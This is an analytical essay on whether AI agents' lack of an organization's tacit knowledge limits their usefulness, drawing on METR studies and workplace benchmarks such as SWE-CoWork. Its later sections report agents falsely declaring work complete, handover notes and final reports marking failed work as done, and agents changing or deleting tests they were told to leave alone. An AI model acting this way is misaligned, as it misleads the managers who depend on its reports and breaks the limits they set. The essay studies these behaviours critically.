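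Patel describes future systems that can do nearly anything a person can, and he gives himself only a 25% chance of having the picture roughly right. His essay isn't evidence about whether agents will acquire tacit knowledge, because it assumes workers who already have it. The simpler version, in which many agents read the same prepared text, works with present models. But staff must keep that text current, because one outdated instruction will mislead every agent that reads it.

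### What organizations give their agents

By 2026 companies had several ways to supply agents with what their staff know. Bakal, who works at Yahoo, describes four and finds fault with the first three in the table below:

| What the agent gets | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Software finds passages that resemble the request and adds them to what the model reads | A passage can resemble the request without helping with the job |
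| Instruction files | Staff write standing notes on a project, often in a file named AGENTS.md | The notes are hard to maintain and can outgrow the space available |
| Tool connections | Standards such as the Model Context Protocol let the agent operate other software | The agent learns how to use a tool, but not when the company would want it to |
| Skills | Staff write a package of instructions for one kind of job | Staff have to write each package and keep it up to date |

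Document search is the most common of these, according to Bakal. Yahoo has gone further and built a collection of 87 skills. Each is supposed to contain everything an agent needs for one coherent action: its purpose, the procedure, the tools, the company's rules, and what to do next. A skill for releasing new software might list the checks to run and the people who have to approve the release. A skill can also include a small program that tests whether the result meets Yahoo's standards, so a person doesn't have to check every time.

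Bakal's case for this effort is close to Albanie's. A model has learned public code and conventions from its training data, but it can't learn one company's private habits from any amount of public data. Bakal even calls the organization of knowledge, rather than the ability of models, the bottleneck for software agents in companies.

Yahoo's results don't establish that much. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week and said their work had improved in other ways. These are the engineers' own estimates, and they don't show how often agents completed tasks with and without the skills. Bakal found no significant difference between newer and longer-serving engineers. If the skills mainly supplied missing context, one might expect newcomers to gain more, though a survey of 67 people could easily miss such a difference.

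Instruction files also have a mixed record. Of the studies Bakal cites, one found that they cut running time by 28%, while another found that they lowered success rates and raised costs by over 20%. Part of the trouble is that an agent has to reread its context for every new task, and the company pays each time. This context also leaves less room in the window for the work itself, and models tend to perform worse as irrelevant text builds up, so a company can't solve the problem by giving the agent everything.

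A company would not want to give an agent all of its context. Albanie's list includes emails and private conversations, which may contain salaries, legal advice or a complaint about a colleague. A company can keep such material from outsiders by running its own system. One reader of Patel's essay, a hardware engineer at a firm with 300,000 employees, said his employer already had an internal chatbot that staff could use with confidential data. Controlling access inside the company is harder. An agent that serves a whole department can safely draw only on what everyone in the department may see, unless the company tracks each person's access rights separately. This weakens the argument that a company can prepare context once and copy it to many agents, because the most sensitive context is the hardest to share this way. Companies may also fail to write down the rules they could. Bakal cites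 a study of 2,303 instruction files that found security or governance constraints in only 14.5% of them.

Some knowledge is unavailable even to an agent with every permission, because nobody has recorded it. Bakal draws on research by Gabriel Szulanski, who found that knowledge often fails to spread inside firms even when people are willing to share it. They may not know why a practice works, or the recipient may lack the background to use it. Recording more meetings would give agents more to read, but it wouldn't capture a judgement that an engineer has never put into words.

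At present, agents often discover this knowledge by getting something wrong. Bakal describes a pattern in which an agent breaks an unwritten convention, an engineer corrects it, and the agent's next attempt breaks another. New employees learn in a similar way, which takes up senior engineers' time. But new employees remember the corrections, while an agent starts its next task without them unless someone has saved them in a form it can read.

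## How much faster people work once they know the project

Employees who remember last month's corrections work faster than people who never received them. How much a time horizon overstates what an agent could do in a job depends partly on the size of this speedup. An eight-hour horizon corresponds to about four hours of an employee's work if knowing the project makes people twice as fast, and less than half an hour if it makes them 18 times as fast. Critics and defenders of time horizons both use METR's range of 5 to 18 times, which is based on only four comparisons.

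### Five issues from METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (short notes that report a fault or ask for a change) from one of METR's internal code repositories. METR's staff needed this work done anyway, and the models could not have seen the solutions in training. One issue asked for two unrelated changes, so the researchers split it in two, which made six tasks.

In Issue 1, a charting program kept crashing because the folder for the charts did not exist. Issue 8, which consisted of a title and one sentence, was that METR's bootstrapping (resampling the data many times to see how much a result varies) did not reweight runs. An outsider had to work out which weights the note referred to and where to apply them, which someone who had worked on the code would already know.

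METR's maintainers fixed the issues. Outside contractors of the kind who time METR's benchmark tasks also tried to fix them, as did three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Maintainers then scored the contractors' and models' solutions by hand, as if reviewing a colleague's proposed change. A solution got 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed small corrections before use, 0.75 if it was usable despite quibbles, and 1 if it was ready as it stood.

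The researchers also had contractors score the solutions. The contractors' scores were much less consistent than the maintainers', with correlations of 50% to 60% compared with 88% to 91%, and contractors took an average of 8 minutes per solution, compared with 3.5 for maintainers. Knowing the project apparently helps people judge work as well as do it.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Ratio | Gap |
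|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16.2 | 76 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | none reported | | | |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 13.8 | 64 min |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none reported | | | |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

Even among these four comparisons, some are inexact. The contractor on Issue 8 spent almost two hours on a solution that the maintainers would have sent back, so the true ratio for that issue is higher than 5.7. The contractor on the second part of Issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task. The researchers also report only one contractor's time for each task, and a different contractor might have been much faster or slower.

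Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten files, was among the easiest for the maintainers and took them less than five minutes. The three models failed all of their roughly 30 combined attempts. That is surprising given the maintainers' time, because even GPT-4o usually managed five-minute tasks on METR's benchmark, but the contractor needed an hour and a half for the same issue, which makes the failure much less surprising.

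Kwa and colleagues concluded that the contractors' times predicted the models' results reasonably well but the maintainers' times did not. For the four tasks that both groups attempted, the table compares the models' average score with the average success rate that each set of human times would predict. These rough predictions use the models' 50% horizons on METR's ordinary tasks, which were 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 minutes for o1. They also assume that each model's 80% horizon was a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical.

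| Model | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

Success rates predicted from the maintainers' times are too high by about 40 percentage points or more for all three models, while those predicted from the contractors' times are within 10 points. Four tasks can't establish much, though, and an average score is not quite the same as a success rate.

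The match may be partly a coincidence, because the contractors and the models struggled with different things. Contractors often didn't know the tools and methods. They asked, for example, what DVC was (a program that tracks versions of data) and what bootstrapping meant. The models knew all this but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. So a contractor spent some of the extra 80 minutes on things a model already knows, and we can't tell from the contractor's total how long it would take to fill the model's own gaps.

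No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, and rerunning it with the same issues would not reveal much. An agent with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on about 88% of 93-minute tasks and 99% of five-minute tasks, if its curve is as steep as the one assumed above. Those predictions are too close to distinguish in a trial with only a handful of issues. A useful repeat would need issues that take contractors days.

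### A fixed cost or a fixed multiple

In METR's trial, the ratio of contractors' times to maintainers' times varies more than threefold, but the gap between them is fairly even, at 64 to 93 minutes. This looks more like a fixed amount of extra time for learning the code than a fixed multiple of the maintainer's time. On the three tasks that took a maintainer five minutes, contractors needed 76 extra minutes on average, or about 16 times as long in total. On an issue that takes a maintainer 20 minutes, 76 extra minutes would bring a contractor's time to about 96 minutes, while a multiple of 16 would bring it to well over five hours. On Issue 8, which took a maintainer 20 minutes, the contractor needed 113, though reaching an acceptable solution would have taken longer.

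The first part of Issue 9 would have been a better test, since it took a maintainer almost four hours. A contractor would need a little over five hours if being new to the project added a fixed amount of time, and about 63 hours if it multiplied the time by a fixed factor. But METR did not report a contractor's time for it.

A second small check supports the same conclusion. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, includes estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues asked their own contractors, who had not spent that time with the code, to attempt six of the tasks. The averages are geometric means, as in METR's main method.

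| Estimated length | Tasks tried | Midpoint of the estimate | Contractors' average time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 4 | 3.9 min | 32.9 min | 8.4 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 | 120 min | 131.6 min | 1.1 |

Unfamiliarity seems to make a large difference to short fixes and almost none to long ones. However, the ratio of 8.4 is uncertain. The 3.9 minutes is the geometric mean of a range that Kwa and colleagues took to run from 1 to 15 minutes, not an estimate for these particular tasks. If all four tasks were near the top of that range, the ratio would be closer to two. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so three of the four exceeded even the top of the range. The ratio also compares a guess with measured times, so some of the difference may come from bad guessing.

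If unfamiliarity slows people down mainly on short tasks, horizons should grow faster when the times come from people who know the code. Kwa and colleagues found this on SWE-bench Verified. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose about sixfold on METR's own tasks (from 6.4 to 39 minutes) and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified (from 50 seconds to 51 minutes). They attribute the steeper growth to time estimates that are too low for the easiest tasks, rather than to the models. Still, we would expect the same pattern if the context multiplier shrinks as tasks get longer.

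Newcomers probably needed a similar amount of extra time on each of METR's tasks because the tasks were all small. Adding comments or creating a missing folder involves a small part of the code, whereas a month-long change might touch most of it and require the newcomer to know why earlier staff built it as they did. An extra 76 minutes would add 16% to an eight-hour task and less than 1% to a month-long one, but a newcomer would need longer than that to learn a large project.

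Figures for onboarding are much larger. Kwa and colleagues cite a range of a few weeks to more than a year, from an article in a human-resources magazine, and add that employees often start to produce something of value about halfway through. Those figures cover a whole job, including much that no single task would require, so they are closer to an upper limit on the learning time for a single task than an estimate of it. No one has measured where, between 76 minutes and a year, a newcomer's preparation time for a month-long task falls.

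### From a multiplier to a delay

Suppose a task takes an employee one month and a newcomer four. If an agent's chance of success depends on the newcomer's time, the agent needs a four-month horizon, two doublings beyond a month-long one, to have a 50% chance of completing the task. In general, if a newcomer takes m times as long as an employee (a context multiplier of m), the agent reaches a 50% chance log₂ m doublings later than it would if its success depended on the employee's time.

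The table converts several multipliers into months, using two doubling times. The first, 207 days, is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, and the second is close to what METR has measured for models since 2023.

| Context multiplier | Doublings | Delay at 207 days per doubling | Delay at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 2.0 | 14 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months |
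| 10 | 3.3 | 23 months | 13 months |
| 18 | 4.2 | 28 months | 17 months |

METR's trial supports the bottom three rows only for tasks that take an employee a few minutes. For month-long tasks, Greenblatt's multiplier of two to four is more plausible because it allows for one to three months of learning, but it is still a guess. If a newcomer needed a year of preparation for a month's work, the multiplier would be 13 and the delay would be about 25 months at the slower pace.

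Of the 40-month delay that Greenblatt disputed, only about 23 months come from the factor of ten for missing context. The rest comes from the reliability adjustment, which he accepted. With his multiplier instead of ten, the total delay is 23 to 30 months. If time horizons double every four months, that total falls to 13 to 17 months.

Kwa and colleagues wrote that a constant error affects a forecast much less than an error in the growth rate, which was clearly true at the time. A month was eight doublings beyond o1's horizon, so a context multiplier would have had to be about 257 to delay a month-long horizon as much as halving the growth rate would.

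METR's 2025 argument gets weaker as horizons approach a month. If the second-hand figure of one work week for the best recent models is right, a month-long horizon is only two doublings away. At four months per doubling, halving the growth rate would delay that horizon by about eight months, while a context multiplier of ten would delay the equivalent work by about 13 months. Anyone who thinks a month-long horizon is near has more reason to care about the size of the multiplier than METR did in 2025.

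These delays all apply only if nobody gives the agent the context and it learns no faster than a newcomer. They also depend on the multiplier for people applying to agents, and the contractors' questions about DVC are a reason to doubt that it does.

### What surgeons and analysts lose when they move

A context multiplier compares how long a newcomer and an insider take to do the same job, so using one means assuming that the newcomer, given enough time, will do the job as well as the insider. Studies of people who work in more than one organization suggest that this assumption is sometimes wrong.

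Many heart surgeons operate at several hospitals in the same year, bringing the same training and general skill to each. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, used this to separate the part of a surgeon's performance that carries over to any hospital from the part that is specific to one.

Huckman and Pisano found that the quality of a surgeon's work at a hospital improved significantly with the number of procedures the surgeon had recently done there. Procedures at other hospitals made no significant difference, although they should have helped if practice built only general skill. In the abstract, reprinted by the blog Healthcare Economist (2009), they describe preliminary evidence that the cause is familiarity with a particular hospital's assets. Those assets plausibly include people, since a surgeon works with an anaesthetist, nurses and technicians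 employed by that one hospital.

Groysberg and Nanda (2004), in *Can They Take it with Them?*, studied records of stock analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996 and found that stars who changed employers did worse immediately, and that their performance stayed lower for at least five years. Analysts research companies and write about their prospects, which seems to depend less on where they work. Groysberg recalls in IESE Insight that many people assumed a star could move from Goldman Sachs to Morgan Stanley and perform as well as before.

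The published version of the study, *Can They Take It With Them?*, breaks the result down by the kind of move:

| Move | Effect on a star analyst's performance |
|---|---|
| To a firm with weaker capabilities, or without teammates | The largest declines |
| To a firm with equal capabilities | A decline that lasted two years |
| To a firm with better capabilities, or with teammates | No significant decline |

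The move between equal firms comes closest to testing the effect of context, because the new employer offers similar resources. Two years is a long time for someone who already knows the profession. But missing information can't fully explain the decline, because analysts who brought teammates with them also had to learn a new firm's systems and habits, and they showed no significant decline. Much of what the others lost was probably their working relationships with colleagues.

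Neither study gives a ratio of working times, so they can't supply a multiplier for the table of delays. They do make it harder to believe that being new to a project simply adds a fixed amount of time to a job as a whole. They also show a kind of loss that more hours on the same task might not repair. In a small example from METR's trial, the contractor on Issue 8 worked for almost two hours and still scored only 0.25.

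The studies' implications for agents are less clear. People learn written rules, develop practical habits and earn their colleagues' trust at the same time, so a study of their performance measures the combined effect. An agent might absorb the written rules in minutes but never acquire the habits or trust. It might also need them less, since an agent drafting an analyst's report doesn't depend on a colleague's goodwill in the way a person does. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same agent with and without access to an organization's context.

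### Developers using AI on code they know well

METR has also studied what happens when people who already know a project use AI to work on it. tuesdaybornwhale, who criticized METR for comparing agents with newcomers, credits METR with taking the problem seriously in this research.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average and had each contributed about 1,500 changes. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues that needed work, and the researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. Because the developers listed the issues first, they couldn't choose easier ones for the AI.

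The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could ignore the AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

The developers took 19% longer on the issues where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning experts 38%.

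Becker and colleagues looked for causes among 21 features of the study and found evidence for five. Two directly concern context. Developers lost more time on issues they rated as familiar, and they often reported that the AI lacked tacit knowledge of the project. One compared it to a new contributor. Another said the model lacked the context to keep a certain line of code that was needed for an old, unusual case, and that such context was very hard to give it. The AI was more useful on unfamiliar work. A developer who had never used Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought it had saved three hours.

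The other three causes were over-optimism about AI, the size and complexity of the projects, and unreliable AI output; the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to be confident about any single cause, and they collected familiarity ratings for only the later half of the issues.

The scoring times from METR's own repository help explain how a capable assistant can slow down an expert. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to judge a solution. If a maintainer can fix an issue in five minutes, handing it to an agent saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 70% of the time, because after a failure the maintainer has spent time on the review and still has to fix the issue. For an issue that takes the maintainer 20 minutes, the threshold is only about 18%. These figures leave out the time to write the request,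 and harder issues take longer to review. Still, they show why context matters so much on short tasks, since people who know the project well work faster and an agent has less time to save them.

METR (2026) has tried to update the 2025 result, which is now old. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task for some time without help.

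| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speedup on projects they knew at least as well as before. If the change is real, better tools outweighed any disadvantage the AI had from lacking their context. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Under the familiarity explanation, their speedup should be larger, but the estimate is smaller. The two new intervals overlap and both include zero, so this is only weak evidence against the familiarity explanation.

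METR calls the new data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, which are the issues where the speedup is largest. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some participants found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it does not claim to know how much more.

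Surveys give higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much more value they were creating with AI. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much (METR, *Featured Research*). METR asked about value because a large speedup can add little value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would have taken far longer by hand, but that nobody would have built without AI. The answers are still self-reports, and the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

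The closest thing to a newer trial is METR's (2026) study of its own staff, which had no control group. It used records of Claude Code sessions from January 2026 to estimate how long seven technical staff would have needed for the same tasks without the agent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. These staff presumably knew their projects well, so agents can evidently save insiders a lot of time on some tasks. But the staff chose which tasks to give the agent, and METR's analyst treats the estimates as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

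## Whether agents can find the context an organization already holds

When METR's staff give Claude Code a task, they can explain what it needs to know. An agent working more independently would have to find this out by searching records or asking the people who know. Simulated workplace benchmarks test whether agents can do this by putting them in an invented organization, where the information they need is in files, messages and colleagues' answers. SWE-CoWork, which appeared in November 2026, is especially useful because it also tested two of the models with every requirement given at the start, which shows how much they lose by having to find out what to build.

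### An invented company with 26 colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 software assignments, each in a different real code repository. The agent joins an engineering organization with 26 simulated colleagues, who have their own responsibilities and know only part of what it needs. It starts with a handoff note that averages a little over 200 words, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the study. The decisive requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The agent can also search a project board, successive versions of documents, chat histories and old proposals for changing the code. It has eight hours to work out what the company wants, build it, test it and write a handover note.

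Some of the records describe designs the company rejected long ago, and others contradict the developers' own messages, according to *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. A colleague may know only some of the requirements, send the agent to someone else or put off answering.

The assignments are also large, with reference solutions that add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average. The benchmark scores an agent's work with tests that the agent can't see. Many are "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the original code and should pass once the new feature works. The agent completes an assignment only if it meets every requirement and breaks nothing that worked before.

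| Model | New-feature tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving, the best of the other nine | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

### What complete instructions change

Xuan and the other researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the full requirements in advance, so that neither had to search or ask. Each model's pass rate on the new-feature tests rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for Astra, but neither model completed any more assignments.

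Astra failed 37% of the tests without the full requirements and still failed about a fifth with them, so supplying the requirements removed a little over two-fifths of its failures. For Seed Evolving, a weaker model, the same gain removed only about a quarter. Most of both models' failures therefore had causes other than missing requirements, which critics who regard missing context as the main obstacle have to explain.

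The result also casts doubt on the idea that agents will do whole jobs once someone closes the context overhang. The researchers closed the part that concerned what to build, but the agents still finished no more of the work. An employer might value the extra features, but someone would still have to find and add whatever was missing.

Failing a single requirement is enough to fail an assignment, which helps explain why the number of completed assignments did not rise. An agent with a 79% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements, independently of the others, would meet all 20 less than 1% of the time. To complete half of such assignments, it would need a chance of almost 97% on each requirement. Real failures tend to cluster, so Astra does better than this, but a large improvement in the tests can still leave the number of completed assignments unchanged.

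The comparison could also have missed a modest benefit by chance. Each condition had only eight completions out of 101, so the true completion rate could have risen by as much as seven percentage points, nearly doubling, if we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples.

A completion rate of 8% also doesn't measure how far missing context reduces a time horizon. A programmer would presumably need days or weeks to write 3,000 lines across 60 files, so an agent with a horizon of about a week might fail many of these assignments even with perfect instructions. Comparing the two conditions is more informative than either completion rate alone, because the assignments and scoring are the same in both.

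Even the full requirements described only what to build. They left out other things an experienced employee would know, such as why earlier staff had arranged the code as they did and which parts tend to break. METR's maintainers had this sort of knowledge when they fixed in five minutes what took contractors more than an hour. However, the models may have seen much of the code in training, because the repositories are open source. A company's private code would be less familiar, and the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would gain from learning it.

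### Asking, following up and finishing

In SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 was good at finding out whom to ask, the skill the "programming savant" was supposed to lack. It sent 93% of its first questions about items on the project board to the colleague responsible for them, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held.

One reason is that Opus often failed to ask again. When colleagues put off answering, it never returned to the question in 153 of 450 cases, about a third. Antipov reports that it still had several hours left. A new employee told "let me get back to you on that" would normally ask again later that day.

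Other models had trouble much earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues zero messages on average and learned barely 2% of the requirements they held. A company using a model like this would have to supply all the context in writing, because the agent won't message colleagues to get what is missing.

In 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, Opus knew the requirement but failed to implement it correctly. That leaves at most 44% for cases where Opus had not learned what it needed, which is close to the share of Astra's failures that disappeared when it received the full requirements. The two figures come from different models and methods, so the closeness may be partly luck, but both suggest that somewhat less than half of the failures came from missing information.

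In 49 runs, Opus also stopped before finishing the assignment. In one project, it declared the work complete while its own notes listed eight unresolved items. A company could perhaps have a program check the agent's list and send the agent back to work if any items remain, but the program would miss requirements that the agent never listed or wrongly ticked off.

Opus's handover notes listed 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A manager who reads such a note can't tell from it which items are wrong. She can check every item, which takes time and knowledge of the project, or trust the note and discover the faults later.

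*Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, found that other models make false reports even more often. In a sample of 2,157 final reports, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement after 52% of failed steps and 73% of successful ones. Such a report was therefore only 1.4 times as likely after a success as after a failure, so it should change a manager's confidence very little.

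Models differed a great deal, as the table shows. The last column multiplies the other two to estimate how often a manager would receive a clean report on work that had failed.

| Model | Steps failed | Failed steps with a clean report | All steps that failed with a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 19% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | 71% |

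Few of these failures happened because agents ran out of time. Only 3% of the reports on failed steps listed the time limit as a reason for stopping. When the same model passed a step in some sessions and failed it in others, the failed sessions lasted about as long as the successful ones. *Multi-step SWE* does not show whether more time would help, because failing agents seldom used all the time they had.

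Agents typically stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed. Missing context can therefore lead to false reports of success. If an agent never learned that a report must also work for customers abroad, it won't write a test for foreign currencies, and every test it does write will pass. It can then report success without contradicting anything it knows. But missing context can't explain Opus's eight unresolved items, because those were in its notes.

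In SWE-CoWork, agents also sometimes ignored written limits. Cornelißen reports that 94 assignments expressly prohibited changes to existing tests, and that agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of them. An employer would object to this even if the new feature worked.

Some of these findings may depend on how the researchers simulated the company. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues. Real colleagues might volunteer a requirement the agent had forgotten to ask about, or get tired of its questions and stop replying. The detailed analysis of behaviour covers only Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra classified that behaviour. The researchers call the links they found between behaviour and results exploratory, and the study has not yet been peer reviewed.

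### Office work outside software

Software is unusual because a program can check so much of the result, so it would be useful to know whether agents are any better at finding context in other office work. AA-Briefcase, a private benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, covers fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes four projects, each several weeks long, with 91 tasks and thousands of files in total. In each task, the agent must produce something a client or manager might ask for, such as a spreadsheet, presentation or memo.

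The files include emails, Slack threads, meeting transcripts and large data exports. A rubric (a list of pass-or-fail criteria) covers whether the agent followed the instructions, found requirements hidden across the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusion. Graders also compare models' submissions in pairs for the quality of their analysis and presentation.

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half the criteria. Weaker models often failed at basic execution, and the kinds of error changed as models improved.

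By early November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the table with an Elo score of 1813, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1800. Claude Fable 5.1, a successor to the model that led in June, had 1669. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess that ranks competitors against one another. In chess, a 144-point lead, like Sonnet 5.5's over Fable 5.1, would give the stronger player an expected score of about 70%. That conversion is only a rough guide here because Artificial Analysis mixes rubric results into its ratings. The ratings show that newer models are better than older ones, but they don't measure how many tasks the best model now completes or how a person would do.

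AA-Briefcase is also less like several weeks in a job than its projects suggest. The tasks in a project share files, but the agent does each one in a separate run and can't see its earlier submissions. By the fourth week, a human analyst would remember which data export had turned out to be unreliable, while the agent has to find this out again from files that may not mention it.

APEX-Agents, from the training-data company Mercor, uses work from consultants, bankers and lawyers. Its tasks have several steps and require the agent to gather information from different sources. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports a best score of 24.0% on 480 tasks, by Google's Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The score is the share of tasks that an agent completes on a single attempt. An agent completes a task only if it meets 100% of the task's rubric, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity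 Index for SWEs*. These models are much older than those that lead SWE-CoWork, so the 24% score is weak evidence of what agents can do on these tasks now.

Geo News' *AI still unprepared to replace humans in office settings, study finds* (2026) reports that Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, believed the models had enough processing power but struggled when information was scattered and ambiguous. A low score alone can't establish this, because the agents might have done badly even if they had been given the right documents. Testing his explanation would require running the same tasks again with the material already gathered, like the second condition in SWE-CoWork. Having the requirements helped in that condition, but most of the failures remained.

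Other benchmarks give the model the material it needs from the start. One is GDPval, a set of realistic tasks that OpenAI built with industry professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* describes a public set of 220 tasks from 44 occupations, which call for documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis lets models run commands and browse the web, then computes Elo ratings from blind comparisons of paired submissions. As with AA-Briefcase, the ratings show which model did better but not whether an employer could have used the result.

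GDP.pdf, a separate benchmark despite the similar name, does report how many tasks models complete when they have the documents. Surge AI built it from 100 prompts and PDF files from professional work in ten fields. A model might have to interpret a drug dosage table that runs over several pages, or find one liability clause in the attachments to a contract. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met 77% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 25% of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* gives a more recent best score of 33.4%, by Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

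So agents leave work incomplete even when no information is hidden from them. The table gives the best available share of tasks a model completed on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to find | Best share completed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-CoWork | Requirements held by colleagues and in records | 7.9%, November 2026 |
| SWE-CoWork with full requirements | Nothing about what to build | 7.9%, November 2026 |
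| AA-Briefcase | Evidence and requirements among thousands of files | 3%, June 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Information in several sources | 24.0%, January 2026 |
| GDP.pdf | Passages in documents it already has | 33.4%, late 2026 |

The roughly 30-point gap between GDP.pdf's 33.4% and AA-Briefcase's 3% can't be attributed to search alone. The scores belong to different models, and the AA-Briefcase tasks come from projects lasting weeks and would probably be harder than questions about a few documents even with the right files open. A long rubric also gives an agent more chances to fail the whole task.

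Two of the rows show how much the last point can matter. With the material supplied, GPT-5.5 met 77% of GDP.pdf's criteria and completed 25% of its tasks. With the full requirements for SWE-CoWork, Astra passed 79% of the new-feature tests and completed 8% of its assignments. Neither had to look for its instructions, yet GPT-5.5's completion rate was about three times Astra's. Differences this large between benchmarks can hide the effect of context, so the most useful evidence comes from running the same assignments with and without it.

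### Standards that nobody puts in the instructions

The tests in SWE-CoWork check requirements written down for the benchmark. Reviewers in a real organization also apply standards that may not appear in any document, such as how much a change should disturb the surrounding code. METR's two comparisons of automatic scoring with human judgement give some idea of how often agents fail to meet these standards.

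The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate in the 2026 comparison was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Poor code quality is the only one of the maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes that has much to do with unwritten standards. A change that doesn't fix the fault is an ordinary mistake that the tests missed, and METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to such basic errors. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how much agents lose by not knowing what a project's maintainers like.

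Maintainers' reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more basic errors in its work. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the failures were due to poor quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than Anthropic's models.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved without being given a private guide to these projects, which suggests that some of what looks like missing context is general good practice. A model can learn from other people's code to avoid needless duplication, but it would have a harder time learning that one maintainer dislikes a certain library because of a bad experience years ago. METR's categories don't separate general practice from this kind of project-specific knowledge, so we can't tell how many of the rejections would disappear as models get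 better at programming in general.

The 2025 comparison also points to weaknesses in general programming practice, since most experienced programmers would add the missing tests and tidy the formatting without being told. Developers have started to build benchmarks for such judgements. FrontierCode 2.0, by the AI coding company Cognition, has 132 tasks and grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it (accept it into the project). Artificial Analysis runs its own version. AI companies can train models on standards that a grader can apply consistently, so this part of the gap may shrink fairly quickly.

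Human reviewers are not entirely consistent either. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted, so no document could tell an agent how to satisfy every reviewer. Some standards had presumably changed, and some decisions may have depended on who was reviewing.

### Context that agents find, miss or could never look up

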